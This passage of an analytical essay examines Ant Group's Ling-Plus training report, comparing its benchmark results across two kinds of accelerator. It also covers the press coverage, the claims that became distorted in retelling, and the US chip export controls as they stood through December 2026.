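The team's main evidence that the switch did no harm is a comparison of the Device A and Device D versions of Ling-Plus on 22 benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the A version scored 82.33 and the D version 82.52. The scores differ by less than one point on 18 of the tests. The A version is ahead on 12 tests and the D version on nine, with one tie.

The larger gaps are probably noise. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, the A version scored 83.73 and the D version 85.65. With 541 prompts, such a gap typically varies by about two points by chance. On AIME, the scores were 33.33 and 26.67, a difference of two problems.

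These results are good evidence that the two versions are about equally capable, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of chip are interchangeable for pre-training, because the team doesn't make clear how much of each version's training ran on the named device. The phrase "using different AI accelerators" could even describe a single model that the team ran on two kinds of chip. By the team's estimate, training Ling-Plus twice from scratch would have cost at least another 46 million RMB, which would be odd for a project meant to save money. The results for the base model, before fine-tuning, also list only one Ling-Plus. The two versions may therefore share most or all of their pre-training and differ only in fine-tuning. In that case, we would expect similar scores whether or not training on 9 trillion tokens with Device A alone would have produced an equally good model.

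## How did the press report it, and what did it show about export controls?

The Ling report made news because Ant Group, a Chinese company, had trained a large model without relying on the best AI chips. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

The 2022 rule limited a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips, which stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. But Nvidia could turn A100s into A800s by blowing tiny fuses on finished chips, and the H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Both stayed legal to export until October 2023, when the government changed the limits to block them.

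By March 2025 the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could still legally buy was the H20. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, say it is about a sixth as powerful as the later H200. The three Nvidia chips that best fit Ant's device table are the A100 or A800, the H800 and the H20, all of which Ant could have bought legally at one time or another.

*Every FLOP Counts* says in its introduction that the supply of chips like the H100 and H800 "has remained constrained in recent years" and that commercial AI services need the same chips at busy times of day. The introduction doesn't mention export controls.

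### Bloomberg's story and Ant's statement

Bloomberg ran a story about the paper on 24 March, 17 days after it went online. Chen (2025), in *Jack Ma-backed Ant touts AI breakthrough on Chinese chips*, combined the paper's figures with information from unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who supplied most of what made the story important. They said Ant had used chips from Alibaba and Huawei and had got results similar to those from Nvidia chips like the H800. One of them added that Ant still used Nvidia chips but now relied mostly on alternatives, including chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, for its latest models. Ant declined to comment.

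A day later the company did comment, in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. Fan (2025), in *Ant Group leverages domestic chips to cut AI training costs*, reported Ant as saying that it had trained models on Chinese-made chips, which cut computing costs by around 20%, and that it had used Nvidia chips as well. So the main claims have three different origins:

| Claim | Technical report | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Ant's statement |
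|---|---|---|---|
| Costs about 20% lower | Yes, on "lower-specification" hardware | Yes, with Chinese chips | Yes, with Chinese chips |
| Chinese-made chips used | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Chips from Alibaba and Huawei | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Results similar to the H800's | Similar scores for unnamed Devices A and D | Yes | Not stated |
| Nvidia chips also used | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
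| AMD chips also used | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

In its statement, Ant confirmed that it used Chinese chips and attributed the saving to them, as the low price of Device A suggested. But Ant was referring to its models in general, and it didn't give the share of Ling-Plus's training that ran on Chinese hardware. The claim about AMD has the least support. None of the best matches for the five devices is an AMD chip, although the match for Device B is weak enough that it could be one. The source may also have meant models newer than Ling-Plus.

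### How the claims changed in retelling

Later reports dropped some of these distinctions. TechNode summarised the Bloomberg story without mentioning that its sources were unnamed. Trivium China's *Ant Group lowers compute costs with new model* (2025), a note from a policy research firm, said the paper claimed Ling-Plus could be trained on "lower-performance domestic GPUs". The paper's phrase is "lower-performance devices", and "domestic" came from the news coverage.

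Other changes turned accurate claims into false ones. The paper's subtitle ends "without premium GPUs", but Li's article for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES was headlined *China Ant Group builds 300B-parameter AI model without Nvidia GPUs*. Ant and Bloomberg's source had both said that the company used Nvidia chips. Republic World's *Jack Ma's Ant Group Demoes Groundbreaking AI Chips* reported that Ant had "unveiled chips", when Ant had only used other companies' chips. It also presented the 20% saving as relative to what OpenAI and Google spend, although Ant had compared two hardware systems for training its own model.

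Bloomberg repeated a mistake from the paper that checking its tables would have caught. Chen wrote that both Ling models beat DeepSeek's equivalents on Chinese-language benchmarks. The Ling team does claim this, but its tables contradict it. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, Ling-Lite scored 73.63 and DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 82.25. Only Ling-Plus, at about 87, was ahead. Ling-Lite's lower score is not a bad result, because it is a far smaller model than DeepSeek-V2.5.

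The experts Bloomberg quoted were more careful than the headlines. Robert Lea, an analyst at its research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, said that Ant's claim, "if confirmed", suggested China was well on the way to self-sufficiency in AI. Robin Yu, chief technology officer of the Beijing company Shengshang Tech, compared winning on a benchmark to finding one weak point in a kung fu master's defence. He said you could then claim to have beaten the master, but real-world use would be the better test. Bloomberg said it had not verified the benchmark results.

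The safety results got no attention from Chen, Fan, TechNode or Republic World. Bloomberg's omission is a little surprising, because its readers might well have wanted to know how often Ling-Plus gives unsafe answers. Its sources said that Ant planned to use the Ling models in health care and finance, where a bad answer can do real damage. The story also covered a medical system that combined DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Ant's own model and was already in use at seven hospitals and health care providers.

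Few people tried Ling-Plus, the larger model. In April 2025, its Hugging Face page showed 46 downloads over the previous month. That count understates its use somewhat, because inclusionAI directed users in mainland China to another site, ModelScope. But hardly anyone has enough memory to run the model, and no commercial hosting service on Hugging Face offered it. Most of the people who discussed Ling-Plus that spring had probably never used it, and were interested in what it implied about American policy.

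### Were the controls failing?

One reading is that the export controls were failing. A financial-technology company had trained a model that competed with Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V2.5, and had saved money by training it partly on chips that Washington could not withhold. If the substitutes were that good, the controls would mainly send Nvidia's customers to Huawei.

The opposite reading is that the controls were working, because they made progress slower and more expensive. The Ling team had too few good chips and had to put extra work into debugging unfamiliar hardware, and its base model still fell short of V3, which DeepSeek had trained on H800s. Defenders of the controls did not expect them to stop China altogether. CSIS argued in its study of DeepSeek that the controls could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

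Even the 20% saving may be partly a result of the export controls. Ant prices Device D, probably an H800, at 27.5 RMB an hour, or about $3.80 at the exchange rate Bloomberg used. DeepSeek's estimate for V3 assumed $2 an hour for an H800. At that price, training Ling-Plus on Device D would have cost about 3.3 million RMB per trillion tokens, far less than the 5.08 million for Ant's cheaper system. The two companies may have counted costs differently. But a ban on new H800s would be expected to raise the price of existing ones, and so increase the saving from using other chips.

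Ling-Plus alone doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because nobody outside Ant knows how much of its training ran on Chinese chips. Later events are more informative, except for the first, a three-month halt in sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip there, and in July it said it would grant the licences. Chinese companies kept the chips they already had, so three months without new sales couldn't show whether they could manage without Nvidia.

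Ant gave a better indication that November, when Luo Ji, the head of its platform technology group, spoke at a conference in Wuzhen. Luo said the company had built a domestic cluster on the scale of 10,000 accelerators, with training stability above 98% and performance comparable to that of international clusters (勃潺, 2025, *2025乌镇互联网峰会:蚂蚁集团已部署万卡规模国产算力群*). If the chips were like Device A and ran at 18% of their peak speed, such a cluster could repeat the whole Ling-Plus run in about four weeks and train the trillion-parameter Ling-1T in about three and a half months.

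That is a lot of computing power, and it suggests that the use of Chinese chips in the 2025 report was not a one-off experiment. However, the only use Luo described was training and running models for security and risk control, such as fraud detection. Luo did not say that Ant had trained Ling-1T there, and did not publish measurements to support the comparison with foreign clusters. In the same speech, Luo named the tight supply and rising cost of computing as a key constraint on AI progress, much as the Ling team had eight months earlier.

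### Chinese chips in 2026

Other companies have since provided clearer evidence. On 17 June 2026, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, although these chips were commonly used to run finished models. Two weeks later, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Shen (2026) reported in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* that it was the largest model yet trained on Chinese chips.

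China Telecom followed in December with Xing4.1-Preview. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the company trained it entirely on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. It has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, so it is almost the same size as Ling-Plus. It fits the description in the DIGITIMES headline, which was published about 20 months earlier.

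So Chinese companies can now train large models without Nvidia chips, which the controls failed to prevent. But the delay is evidence that the controls, or at least the weakness of Chinese hardware, mattered. Training on Chinese chips also still takes extra work. China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's design to suit the chips, and Chi and Xu credit this change and improvements to the training system with a 15 to 30% gain in speed. They also report that Yan Junjie, who founded the AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. This admission is more convincing because it appeared in the Global Times, which has every reason to stress success.

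Chinese demand for American chips is another test of whether Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's. If they were, Chinese companies would have little reason to buy the H200, a stronger chip than anything the earlier rules allowed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, began to consider H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Tang and Tran list the conditions, including that total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users and that the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, where they incur a 25% tariff.

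From December 2025 to May 2026, the US government approved 879,000 shipments of Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 75,000 for Ant's affiliate Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But in July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

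Beijing was part of the reason. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing required its own import licences and that the first deliveries under them, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Even so, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

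These figures suggest that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips and that their own government is holding them back. This fits what Tang and Tran argued in February, that H200 sales would relieve China's shortage of computing power in the short term without changing its plan to replace American chips. FDD (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, likewise argues that the sales give China time to make the switch.

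The reading that stresses costs fits March 2025 better. Ant still used Nvidia chips, and its model trailed one trained on H800s. The case that the controls are failing has become much stronger since mid-2026, though US senators still cite estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's. Smuggling and other leaks make it harder to judge what the controls achieve. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). To the extent that Chinese models depend on those chips, their success reflects poor enforcement rather than good Chinese hardware.

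### The rules in December 2026

The newest rule deals with rented computing power. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting restricted chips in a data centre abroad. BIS ended this with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November without the usual public consultation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their access. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

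The rule leaves some room for smaller projects. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the cap, above which BIS must approve any further capacity, as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's figure is its peak speed in teraFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H200 this is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

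so the cap allows about 760 of them. At the efficiency Ant reports for Device D, which has the same peak speed, 760 chips could train a model like Ling-Plus in just under four months. Ling-1T would take about 15 months, by which time it would be badly out of date. The cap therefore does little to stop a Chinese company from training another Ling-Plus abroad, but it is a real obstacle to training a much larger model.

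A company could try to get around the cap by splitting a training run across several sites. Tang and Tran describe this weakness in such limits, and the rule is meant to address it by counting digitally linked facilities as one. This could be hard to enforce, and low-communication methods like Ant's EDiT may make it easier to spread a run across data centres that look unconnected.
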